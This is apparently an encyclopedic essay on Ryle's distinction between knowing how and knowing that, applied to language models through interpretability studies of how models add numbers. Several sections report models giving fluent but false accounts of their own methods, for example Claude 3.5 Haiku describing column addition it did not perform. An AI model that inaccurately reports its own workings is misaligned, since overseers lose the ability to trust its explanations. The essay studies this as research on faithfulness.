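# Knowing how and knowing that in language models

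## Knowing how, knowing that, and how a language model works

Knowledge-how, or know-how, is knowledge of how to do something, such as swim, make a pie or play the piano. Philosophers contrast it with knowledge-that, which is knowledge of a fact, such as that Turin is in Italy. Gilbert Ryle made the contrast prominent in modern philosophy when he argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that know-how is a separate kind of knowledge. Philosophers have disagreed since then about whether he was right.

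The dispute has more recently been extended to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, but when asked how they do it, they sometimes answer falsely. For example, a model can add two numbers correctly and then describe a method it did not use. It is therefore unclear whether such a skill amounts to knowledge, and how to find out what a model knows if asking it is not enough.

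### The two camps

Intellectualism is the view that knowing how to do something is, or requires, knowing some fact about how to do it. Anti-intellectualism is the view, associated with Ryle, that know-how is not a kind of knowledge-that and that people can exercise know-how without any knowledge-that.

Each view has some obvious support. Ryle remarked that no set of truths would turn a stupid player into a clever one just by being told to him. He also argued that intellectualism leads to an infinite regress. In favor of intellectualism, "Mary knows how to make pasta" seems very similar to "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and knowing where to find a newspaper is plainly knowing a fact, namely that a certain place sells them. An intellectualist says that Mary's knowledge of how to make pasta is also knowledge of a fact, because she knows, of some recipe, that it is a way for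 her to make pasta. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, anti-intellectualism was long the received view, and intellectualism has returned in new versions only in the last twenty years or so.

The camps do agree that ability is not enough for know-how. Ability here means reliable success at a task under suitable conditions, whatever explains the success. A high test score shows that a model has an ability, but it does not settle whether the model knows how to do the task in the sense that the philosophers dispute.

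### Declarative and procedural memory

Psychologists make a distinction similar to Ryle's, between declarative and procedural memory. Declarative memory is long-term memory that a person can consciously recall and report, such as the capital of Venezuela. Procedural memory is expressed in performance and does not depend on conscious recall. Many writers treat the two distinctions as the same, usually on the basis of a single patient's case.

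H.M. was a man with severe epilepsy. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including hippocampal tissue, and afterwards H.M. could not form new memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he watched his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember having done the task before and it did not even feel familiar, as Stanley and Krakauer recount in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013).

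Opponents of intellectualism have built an argument on the case:

1. The procedural memory system is distinct from the declarative one.
2. The procedural system alone stores know-how about movement.
3. The declarative system alone stores knowledge-that.
4. So some know-how does not require knowledge-that.

In *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, Bzdak uses the case of H.M. against Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, whose 2001 paper did much to revive intellectualism. Bzdak argues that if H.M. could acquire and keep new know-how but no new knowledge-that, then know-how cannot be a kind of knowledge-that.

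The best-known reply is that H.M. had to be told what the task was every time he did it. He could not have begun without the instructions, so the procedural system alone did not hold everything he knew about mirror drawing. Stanley and Krakauer add a later study in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose function was not obvious from looking at them. The patients got better at using the tools from day to day, but only when somebody explained the tools to them again each day. Needing these reminders counts against calling the patients skilled, as it would for a tennis player who had to be told every day what a racket is for.

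Mirror drawing may also be partly conscious. Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, suggest that H.M. may have used explicit strategies within each session and forgotten them by the next. In later experiments, other participants moved a cursor that the experimenters had mirror-reversed, and reported where they meant to aim. Based on their reports, explicit strategies accounted for over 90% of the learning.

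Neither reply explains everything. Repeated instructions can explain how H.M. was able to start the task, and strategies can explain how he improved within a session, but he also retained something from one day to the next that he could not report. Stanley and Krakauer accept this and attribute it to "motor acuity", meaning smoother and less variable movement. They hold that a skill consists of acuity together with knowledge of what to do, so on their account H.M. gained a component of a skill but not the skill itself. Whether this concession hurts intellectualism depends on whether acuity is part of know-how or merely something one needs in order to have it. That looks like a philosophical question, which more mirror-drawing sessions would not answer.

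De Brigard goes further in *Know-How, Intellectualism, and Memory Systems*, arguing that the two memory systems are less separate than textbooks suggest, and that philosophers who appeal to H.M. tend to assert that know-how matches procedural memory without much argument. He thinks the philosophers' categories do not correspond to the psychologists' at all, so he does not take the overlap between the memory systems as support for intellectualism. If he is right, a similar discovery about a language model, such as that it stores facts in one part of the network and procedures in another, would not settle the philosophers' dispute either.

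Research on language models repeats the confusion. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, define declarative knowledge as "knowing that" and procedural knowledge as "knowing how", and cite Ryle for both. They gave 32 models questions from 13 datasets, along with hints that another model, GPT-4, had extracted from worked solutions. Some hints gave the facts needed to answer a question, and others gave a step-by-step plan. The facts helped more on most datasets, while the plans helped more on elementary arithmetic. But a plan in a prompt is a set of sentences, which in the philosophers' terms is knowledge-that about how to do the task. The experiment therefore measured how well models of 2023 used two kinds of written advice. It did not test whether those models had skills that they could not put into words.

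### What happens inside a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computation consists of many simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers, and it uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever a user types; a large model has billions of them. The model computes the activations afresh for each input by combining that input with the weights.

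A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input text to a list of probabilities for the next token, one for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token from the list, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 passes. Any working the model does within a single pass exists only as activations, which no user sees.

Training starts from a very large collection of text, most of it by human writers. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the network with weights $\theta$ assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the weights so as to reduce

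$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

This quantity is small when the network gives high probability to what the writers wrote. Nobody supplies a procedure for translating French or for adding. The training program keeps whatever changes to the weights improve the predictions, and the resulting method may be one that no person has ever used or described. The developers do not know what the method is unless they examine the network.

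Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller amount of chosen material. This material includes sample conversations, people's judgements about which of two replies is better, and problems whose answers a program can check. Training on checkable problems usually rewards a right answer however the network reached it, while training on human judgements rewards explanations that people like. Neither method, in its usual form, rewards an explanation for matching the computation it is supposed to explain.

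A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and can then use as input. It lets the model write down an intermediate result in one pass and use it in a later one, much as people use scrap paper. Developers now train their leading models to write long chains of thought on hard problems.

A model's answer and its later account of how it reached that answer come from separate computations. Suppose a user asks whether 221 is a prime number and the model, without any chain of thought, answers "No". When the user asks how it worked that out, the model writes that it tried dividing by small primes and found that 13 × 17 = 221. The model produced "No" in one forward pass. It produced the account in several dozen later passes, whose input was the question, the answer and the request for an explanation. The arithmetic in the account is correct, but it would be correct whether or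 not the earlier pass did any trial division. The earlier pass may instead have used an association, stored in the weights, between 221 and lists of composite numbers.

The separation is only partial. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, later passes can draw on some of the activations computed for earlier text, so traces of how the answer arose could in principle inform the account. But training to predict human text does little to encourage that use. It rewards writing the sort of thing a person would write after answering such a question, such as a mention of trial division.

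A self-description is a model's statement about how it produced its own output. A self-description or a chain of thought is faithful if it correctly reports what caused the output. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can help cause the answer, which a later account cannot do. It is therefore more likely to be faithful, though the network may still compute the answer in a way that the written steps leave out.

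### Skill and description: four cases

The ability to do something and the ability to describe how one does it can occur together or separately, and there are four cases to distinguish. The examples below about people all come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

A person can do something and also correctly describe how they do it. Charlie, for example, learns to change a light bulb from a book of household instructions and can repeat the steps. A model is in a comparable position if it multiplies two long numbers column by column in its chain of thought, later describes this as its method, and actually relied on the written steps to get the product. An experimenter can test whether it relied on them by changing a digit halfway through and checking whether the result changes.

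A person may also be able to do something without being able to describe it. A punch-drunk boxer fights well against left-handers, but can explain how only by swinging his fists and saying "this is the way". Among machines, an extreme example is a network trained only on records of chess games, which outputs moves but has no words in its vocabulary to explain them. Information that guides a performance but that the performer cannot state is often called tacit knowledge.

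The reverse also happens. Suppose a pupil watches a swimmer while an instructor correctly says that this is a way the pupil could swim too. The pupil now has a correct answer to the question of how to swim, and can point to it, but still cannot swim. Similarly, a model can state the rules of long multiplication correctly but get the product of two twenty-digit numbers wrong when it has to answer immediately.

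Other people can do a thing but describe falsely how they do it. When ball players catch a ball, they shift their gaze ahead of it one or more times, but they believe they watch it the whole time. A language model is similar if it adds by one method but outputs a description of another, such as the carrying of digits taught at school. Neither the players nor the model need be lying, since a description can be false without any intention to deceive. The example doesn't refute intellectualism by itself, because an intellectualist can reply that the players also have a true belief about how to catch, which shows in their eye and hand movements rather than in what they say.

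This combination of real skill and false description is the central case because it is the hardest of the four for a questioner to notice. If a model cannot describe its method, the questioner knows that the description is missing. If it can recite a procedure but not carry it out, a test will show that. But if it answers correctly and fluently describes a method it did not use, the correct answers make the description more believable. Checking more answers of the same kind does not help, because both methods give the same answers to those questions.

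The rule a model states and the computation it performs can give the same answers on some inputs and different answers on others. Suppose a hospital asks a model which patients need a scan first, and the model's choices match those of experienced doctors. The model's stated criterion is blood pressure, but its computation depends mostly on age, which rises and falls with blood pressure among this hospital's patients. The staff have good evidence that the model works but a false belief about when it will keep working, and the model may give low priority to a young patient with dangerously high blood pressure.

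## How language models add numbers and how they say they do it

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, can add two two-digit numbers in a single forward pass, without writing out any steps. Anthropic's researchers traced how it added 36 and 59, then asked it how it had got the answer. Its explanation did not match the process they had traced. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a short account of the case.

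### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Children at school learn to add 36 and 59 in columns. They add the ones, 6 + 9 = 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Then they add the tens and the carried 1, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. They have to add the ones first because the tens digit depends on the carry.

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems instead to use several parallel paths. The researchers found them by breaking the model's activations down into features, patterns that each respond to some recognisable property of the input or output, and tracing which features influence which. One path estimates the size of the sum. It includes a feature for adding a number near 57, which feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for a sum near 92. Another path works out the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that combination,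 which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

Neither path is enough alone. A sum near 92 might be 91 or 94, and a sum ending in 5 might be 45 or 85. But 95 is the only number ending in 5 that lies within five of 92. In general, an estimate that is off by less than five, together with the right last digit, always determines the sum. The network does not look for the nearest suitable number as a separate step. Each path raises the probability of the answers compatible with it, and 95 is compatible with both. (There is also a path of intermediate precision, so talk of two paths simplifies a little.)

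The researchers then suppressed some of these features to test whether the model depended on them. When they suppressed the features for the number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as one would expect if it were now adding 9 and 9 in the ones place. When they suppressed the features for the number ending in 9, the model answered 91, but the same reasoning would lead one to expect 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact figures.

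Adding 39 and 59 in columns also gives 98, so the answer alone does not count against the schoolbook method. The better evidence against it is that the estimate persisted when the work on the last digit was disrupted. In column addition, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones, and a feature that means "near 92" has no use.

The model also uses this method in different contexts, so it is not a memorised answer to one question. The feature for combining a 6 with a 9 is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model predicted 1995 as the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for combining two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998.

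To find out whether the model could describe any of this, the researchers gave it the sum in a conversation and asked for a one-word answer. It answered 95. When they briefly asked how it had got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The researchers traced the 95 in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method for the chat.

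Part of Claude's reply is close to the truth, because one path does combine the 6 with the 9. But the researchers did not find the carry or the tens column that Claude described, and Claude left out the estimate. Anthropic says that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its own strategies, and suggests that it learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such guidance. This fits how developers train these models, but one exchange is not enough to test it.

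### Numbers as positions on circles

Anthropic's features show what parts of a network respond to. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, asked instead how a network represents a number. They studied three smaller models with public weights, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

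They found that in all three models, the activations for a number place it on several circles and on a straight line along which numbers increase. Each circle has a period $T$, so the numbers go once round it every $T$ steps. The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, because a number's position there depends only on its last digit. On the circle of period 2, all even numbers share one position and all odd numbers share another. The number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi a/T$, and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle.

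Addition then becomes rotation, like turning a clock's hand to find the time five hours from now. On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 sits at 216 degrees and 8 at 288. Adding 8 to 6 means turning another 288 degrees from 216, which gives 504 degrees. That is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 4, which is the last digit of 14.

A network has no protractor, so to speak. What it has are the coordinates of the two numbers, and it needs the coordinates of their sum. Two identities from school trigonometry provide them:

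$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} = \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi b}{T} - \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi b}{T}$$

$$\sin\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} = \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi b}{T} + \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi b}{T}$$

On the circle of period 10, the coordinates of 6 are about (−0.81, −0.59) and those of 8 are about (0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95), or about −0.81, and the second gives about 0.59. These are the coordinates of 4. The calculation only involves multiplying and adding coordinates, with no carrying.

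To test whether GPT-J uses the circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched activations, which means copying them from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with a reconstruction of the right number's, built only from the line and the four circles. GPT-J's score for the right answer rose by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial reconstruction. So the line and circles together hold most of the information about the number that GPT-J uses to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that components mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers to the last token of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

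The evidence is weakest for the rotation itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark only hypothesise that the models use the trigonometric identities, and they could not isolate this computation in the network. They also allow that a model may combine rotation with other methods. The representation of the sum had less influence on the answer in Llama than in the other two models.

### An addition module that also handles months

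In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report that 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer, do most of the layer's adding. Setting the output of these neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while doing the same to all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%.

The neurons divide into groups, one for each of the circles, which here have periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group solves its own small addition problem, in which only the remainder after dividing by the period counts. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses 6 + 8 as its example:

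| Period of the circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 14, which is the same position as 4 |

These results fit 4 and 24 as well as 14. The larger circles rule out 4 and 24. On the circle of period 20, 14 is at a different position from both, and on the circle of period 100 no other number below 100 shares its position. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the parallel computations as ambiguous in isolation but unambiguous together. The same is true of the estimate and the last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

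The circle of period 100 has a different position for each of these numbers, but the model probably uses the small circles for added precision. On the large circle, 14 lies close to 13 and 15, while on the circle of period 2 it lies directly opposite both. When Feucht and colleagues silenced only the two neurons that handle odd and even, the model gave more probability to neighbouring wrong answers.

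Llama also uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked what month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers, rather than going round a circle of twelve months. The researchers showed this by patching, which means copying activations from one prompt into another. Activations from "6 + 8 =" tended to make the model answer February when copied into a question about months, and activations from the question about August tended to make it answer 14 when copied into an unrelated sum. Across the questions about months, this second kind of patch produced the predicted number more than 60% of the time, if answers exactly 100 too high are also counted.

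Llama often gets questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?" wrong. Patching showed that in 63% of the months questions it got wrong, it had computed the correct sum (30 in this example) but failed to turn it into a month. Feucht and colleagues were also surprised to find that Llama could not do modular arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24 when asked explicitly. So a model may go from 14 to February without being able to give the remainder when 14 is divided by 12.

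To test whether the circles cause the answers, the researchers moved the model's activations to the positions for a different sum. The month changed as predicted, but to get this result they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and such large activations do not arise when the model answers an ordinary question. Goodfire calls the resulting story "compelling, but incomplete". The result shows that the circles can control the answer, but not that they control it alone at their normal size.

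Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, give a further reason for caution. Llama was always right on months questions whose sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% of the time with sums up to 96. The researchers then trained it to make the circles more regular, without rewarding correct answers, and accuracy rose to 73.3%. When they copied just the improved circles back into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. The training must therefore also have changed something outside the circles that matters for the answer.

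Other models may not add in this way. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes circuits (sets of connected components that carry out a computation) that each handle one digit position, and says that researchers still lack a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models. Research on these other models examines how they add rather than how they describe it, so it cannot show that the mismatch in Claude is common.

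### What the mismatch shows

The method that Claude 3.5 Haiku described is a good way to add 36 and 59, and much the same answer would have been correct if the researchers had asked how one adds them. The model can presumably also carry out this method if a user asks for written steps, because column addition is easy for a model of its kind. If so, it described a procedure it has, but not the one that produced this 95 in a single forward pass. This makes it harder to credit the model with knowing how to add on the grounds that it can state a rule for adding.

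In at least some models, written carries can affect what the model writes later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studies written addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers have published versions from successive stages of its training. When Dalton blocked the final version from using passages about carries in its earlier working, its later predictions changed more than when the blocked passages were comparable ones chosen at random. That version was also 6.2 percentage points more accurate with written working than without it, on problems where it finished both kinds of answer.

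Dalton could read the network's internal carries off its activations with a simple classifier, but could not reliably change the answer by changing them. One method of intervention produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of test cases for the final version, and another never did. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding out how networks work, reports a similar result with Llama. A variable for "carry the one" seemed to appear in the middle layers, but the test failed completely when the researchers used randomly chosen comparison problems. These failures mean that a carry in the written working is not evidence of one in the forward pass. They don't prove that the models never carry internally, since the researchers may have looked in the wrong place.

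The model's reply was a past-tense statement about what it had done, so it should be judged as a report of its method, even if the question could also be read as asking why the answer is right. A person who sees at a glance that 36 + 59 is 95 may also explain it in columns, to show that the answer is right rather than to report how they got it. The model may well have learned this habit from such people.

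The tracing is open to more serious doubt, because Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The model could be carrying digits in the part that the researchers did not trace. But a hidden carry would not explain why the model also estimates the sum, which its reply never mentions.

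The mismatch also comes from a single reported exchange with an older model. No published test appears to repeat the question over many sums, or to put it to newer models while tracing how they add. The closest test, in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), concerns multiplication. It changes one of the intermediate products a model has written down and checks whether the model's final sum changes by the same amount. This tests the working a model writes before its answer rather than an explanation it gives afterwards. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) studies more broadly whether training can make models' explanations match their internal processes. One exchange is enough to show that a model can add correctly and still give a fluent but wrong explanation of how it did so, but not to show how often this happens.

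Someone who cannot look inside a model could still learn something about how it adds from its mistakes. For example, 31 + 42 = 73 involves no carrying, so a model that added in columns could not get 63 or 83 by forgetting a carry. A model that combined an estimate of the sum with the correct last digit might give either answer if its estimate was bad.

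## Ryle's regress argument and neural networks

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 in a single forward pass, without reading or writing any rule for addition. Ryle argued that people, too, must often act without consulting a rule. If they had to consult one intelligently before every intelligent act, they could never begin. Philosophers call this the regress argument. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), Ryle compared the situation to a world where nobody can get a loan because nobody has any money. He returned to the subject in a chapter of the same name in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). The argument is the most famous objection to intellectualism, but philosophers disagree about how it goes and what Ryle meant it to refute.

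### The regress from contemplation

The best-known version of Ryle's regress argument is a reconstruction that Stanley and Williamson published in 2001 and then criticised. A proposition here is what a declarative sentence states, and contemplating one means bringing it to mind.

1. Anyone who does something employs knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowledge of how to do something is knowledge of some proposition.
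3. Anyone who employs knowledge of a proposition contemplates that proposition.
4. Contemplating a proposition is itself something a person does.

Suppose Mary makes pasta. She uses her knowledge of how to make it. If intellectualism is true, this is knowledge of a proposition, namely that following a certain recipe is a way to make pasta. To use that knowledge, she has to contemplate the proposition. But contemplating it is also something she does, so she must use her knowledge of how to contemplate it, which is knowledge of another proposition that she has to contemplate too. Mary would therefore have to contemplate infinitely many propositions to make one plate of pasta. People do make pasta, so at least one premise must be false. Opponents of intellectualism say the false premise is that know-how is knowledge of a proposition.

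Cath (2008), in *A Practical Guide to Intellectualism*, adds that the series must not loop, because a series that alternated forever between the same two acts would require only two acts. The possibility of a loop does little to help the intellectualist, since each new proposition is about how to contemplate the previous one and is therefore more complicated.

Stanley and Williamson deny that people employ know-how in everything they do. Their character Hannah digests her food, but digesting is not something one knows how to do, and if she wins a fair lottery, she wins without knowing how. They would limit the premise to intentional actions. One of Ryle's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, fits this limit. A clown who tumbles on purpose employs know-how, but a clumsy person who tumbles by accident does not.

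They cite a 1975 observation by Carl Ginet against the premise about contemplation. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door automatically. The person uses their knowledge that this will open the door, but does not need to formulate that proposition, aloud or in their mind.

A defender of the regress could answer that this person does contemplate the proposition, but automatically, as people digest food. But then contemplating is not an intentional action, so it requires no know-how, and the regress stops after one step. Alva Noë suggests instead that the contemplation is intentional but unconscious, which would keep the regress going. Cath accepts that this is possible but finds no reason to believe it. This version of the argument therefore fails to refute intellectualism. Ginet's door example still supports Ryle's belief that people can act intelligently without reciting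 anything to themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars think this was all he set out to show.

A language model comes closest to contemplating a rule when it reads a statement of one, and a forward pass can run without any such statement. The computer that runs the network does follow instructions, but these only tell it to multiply and add numbers, and they are the same whether the model is doing a sum or translating French. None of them is a rule about carrying digits or conjugating verbs. The regress can stop at the chip, because its wiring multiplies directly, without a further instruction for how to multiply.

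Ryle imagined an opponent asking how rules could govern what people do if people did not think of the rules before or while acting. One possible answer comes from neural networks, where training can adjust the weights until the outputs fit a rule, even if nobody states it. This does not prove that people work the same way, and it is far from clear that a forward pass is an intentional action.

It also doesn't follow that the network knows how to add. A pocket calculator adds without consulting a statement of the rules of arithmetic, and few people would say that this gives it know-how. It doesn't follow either that the network represents no facts. Ginet's person knows a fact about the door without bringing it to mind, and a network may also represent a fact that doesn't appear in its output. The sum of 14 that Llama computed as an intermediate step toward "February" may be an example.

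### The employment regress

Cath also constructs a version that does not depend on contemplation, which he calls the employment regress. Its key premise is that anyone who employs knowledge of a proposition also employs knowledge of how to employ that knowledge, and that the two are separate states. If intellectualism is true, the know-how is knowledge of a second proposition. Employing that requires more know-how, which is knowledge of a third proposition, and so on. To make her pasta, Mary would have to possess and use infinitely many pieces of knowledge, though she need not bring anything to mind.

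The chess player example in Ryle's address makes the premise attractive. The player might memorise every maxim a good player could teach him, and even think of the right one at the right moment, yet not see how to apply it. If he were told a further fact about how to apply it, he would still have to apply that fact.

Another of Ryle's examples, however, suggests that being able to use a fact is part of knowing it. Someone can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but, when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, cannot say how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle says we would deny that this person still knows the distance from Oxford to Henley. If he is right, it is no longer obvious that a person needs separate know-how to use a fact.

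Intellectualists also object, more simply, that using one's knowledge may be more like a reflex than an action, and so may not require know-how. Stanley adds that if using knowledge of a fact always required further know-how, there would be no principled reason to deny that using know-how does too. The regress would then apply to Ryle's view as well as his opponents'.

This charge is hard to answer. In *Regarding a Regress*, Cath (2013) shows that if people employ know-how in everything they do, an endless series follows even without intellectualism, because employing know-how is also something people do. Everyone therefore has to accept that people sometimes employ know-how directly, and an intellectualist can say the same about knowledge of facts. Cath considers the employment regress the most basic and plausible argument of its kind, but concludes that it fails.

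Weatherson (2017), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, defends Ryle by arguing that skills are dispositions. If a string is disposed to produce middle C when someone strikes it, nothing further has to come between the stroke and the note. But Weatherson thinks that knowledge of facts is also a kind of disposition, and he grants that in theory it too could stop a regress. He doubts that it could do so in practice, because people constantly need skill to bring the right considerations to bear on a problem.

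A network can use stored information without first retrieving instructions for using it. Suppose a model's weights store the information that Turin is in Italy, and a user asks which country Turin is in. If early layers retrieve this information, later layers can turn it into the answer "Italy" by combining the activations they receive with their own weights.

A network can still compute a result and fail to use it. When Llama named the wrong month, for example, it had often computed the right sum. This resembles a chess player who recalls the right maxim but cannot apply it. A follower of Ryle would say that the model lacked a skill, but an intellectualist could say that it lacked knowledge of a fact, such as that the thirtieth month from the start of a year is June. The experiment by Feucht and colleagues does not show which description is correct.

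### Can an automatic process be intelligent?

The version in Weatherson's paper avoids the restriction to intentional actions by starting from intelligence instead. It combines three claims:

1. Intelligent action requires the triggering of a prior representation of knowledge relevant to the action.
2. Triggering a representation, when done well, is itself an intelligent action.
3. Some actions, such as making a move in chess, are intelligent.

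Together they lead to a regress, because each intelligent act of triggering would require another. Stanley answers that triggering is automatic, so people can do it well or badly but not intelligently or stupidly. Weatherson replies that people do call automatic things stupid, such as forgetting a friend's birthday. He also gives an example in which a friend asks Suzy whether a party will be a success. She remembers that Jack, who tends to ruin parties, is away in Ohio, and says that it will. It was smart of her to think of Jack, and it would have been stupid to consider an alien invasion, although she did not first decide which possibilities to consider. Weatherson concludes that intelligent action does not always require triggering knowledge first.

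An intellectualist might accept this and say that Suzy's skill is just her knowledge of what is relevant, which guides her without any triggering. Weatherson answers with two people who have such knowledge but lack the skill. Alice knows that the money she has already spent on video equipment should not affect whether she replaces it, but she cannot put it out of her mind. Bob knows that a certain transformation often helps with puzzles like the one he is working on, and would say so if asked, but it never occurs to him. These cases are persuasive because they are ordinary, but they support a narrower conclusion than Ryle's. Weatherson claims only that intellectual skill is not identical to knowledge of facts. He leaves open whether we attribute such knowledge when we say that someone knows how to do something.

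The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way for intellectualists to resist this kind of regress. An action can manifest know-how because the know-how guides it, or merely because the action is evidence of the know-how, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. If a driver's check of the blind spot is intelligent only because it is evidence of know-how, there is no further act of guidance to assess and the regress does not begin. This reply seems to fit Suzy's case less well, since it is natural to think she remembered Jack because she is good at judging what matters.

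Transformers also select what is relevant through attention, a mechanism that determines how much the computation at each point in a text draws on each earlier token. The network computes these amounts from its activations, so selection need not depend on a prior selection. But Stanley and Weatherson disagree about whether selection can be intelligent when it is automatic.

A model could also be in Alice's position. It might correctly state that past spending is irrelevant, but become less likely to recommend new equipment as the sum already spent goes up. An experimenter could test for this with pairs of prompts that differ only in that sum. If the recommendation changed, the sum would be affecting it even though the model states that the sum is irrelevant. Adding another true statement to the prompt might or might not correct this.

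### Carroll's tortoise and a rule in a prompt

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets the tortoise to accept the further premise that if the first premises are true, the conclusion is true. The tortoise still does not accept the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, and he never finishes.

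Ryle retells the story with a dull pupil in place of the tortoise. The pupil understands the premises and the conclusion, and recites each further premise his teacher supplies, but never sees that the conclusion follows. Ryle thinks the teacher's mistake is to treat a rule of inference as an extra fact. Knowing such a rule, he says, means being able to move from some facts to others, and people show that they know it by reasoning correctly rather than by quoting it.

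Stanley replies that the pupil does not understand the premises. This reply assumes that understanding the word "if" involves being disposed to draw such conclusions, so a pupil who never draws them has not grasped what it means. Williamson, Stanley's ally on know-how, has criticised this theory of meaning. An intellectualist could also say that the pupil knows the rule but does not represent it in the practical way that know-how requires.

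The same problem arises for a language model that receives a rule in its prompt. Modus ponens, for example, is the rule that one may conclude Q from the statements P and "if P, then Q". A user writes out this rule, adds "The valve is open" and "If the valve is open, the tank is filling", and asks what follows. The rule mentions neither valves nor tanks, so to apply it the network has to match "the valve is open" with P and "the tank is filling" with Q, and then give high probability to the words of Q.

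Suppose the network fails, and the user adds a line stating what P and Q stand for in this case. The network must now combine that line with the rule. If it fails again, the user can add that the correct answer is therefore "The tank is filling". But the network still has to copy the answer from that line instead of, say, continuing with another example. However much text the user adds, a forward pass eventually has to turn it into an output without further instructions for doing so.

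A chain of thought does not change this, even though the model writes the additional text itself. No written reasoning precedes the first token of a chain of thought, so if a model needed such reasoning before it could produce any token well, it could never start. For each later token, a forward pass still has to use the existing text without further written guidance.

Ryle stipulates that nothing the teacher adds helps the pupil, but additional text, such as written intermediate results, can help a model a great deal. Ryle would have no reason to object, since he thought stated rules were useful for teaching beginners. The regress shows only that written rules are not enough on their own.

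A correct answer about the tank does not show that the model used the written rule, because it probably learned to make such inferences in training. To test whether the written rule matters, the user could replace modus ponens with an absurd rule, such as "From P and 'if P, then Q', conclude that Q is false." If the model then answered that the tank is not filling, this would be good evidence that the written rule affected its answer. But the network would still be applying the absurd rule without a second rule for applying it.

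### What was Ryle trying to explain?

Ryle mainly attacked the "intellectualist legend", the view that an action is intelligent only if the person's contemplation of relevant propositions guides it. Most of these versions of the argument instead treat him as trying to show that know-how is not a kind of knowledge-that. Cath reads his argument against the legend as a dilemma. If the contemplation must itself be intelligent, there is a regress. If it need not be, it may guide the person badly, as when a soldier accepts all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy but applies them foolishly. Cath thinks the argument succeeds against the legend. But an intellectualist can reject the legend and still hold that know-how is knowledge of facts.

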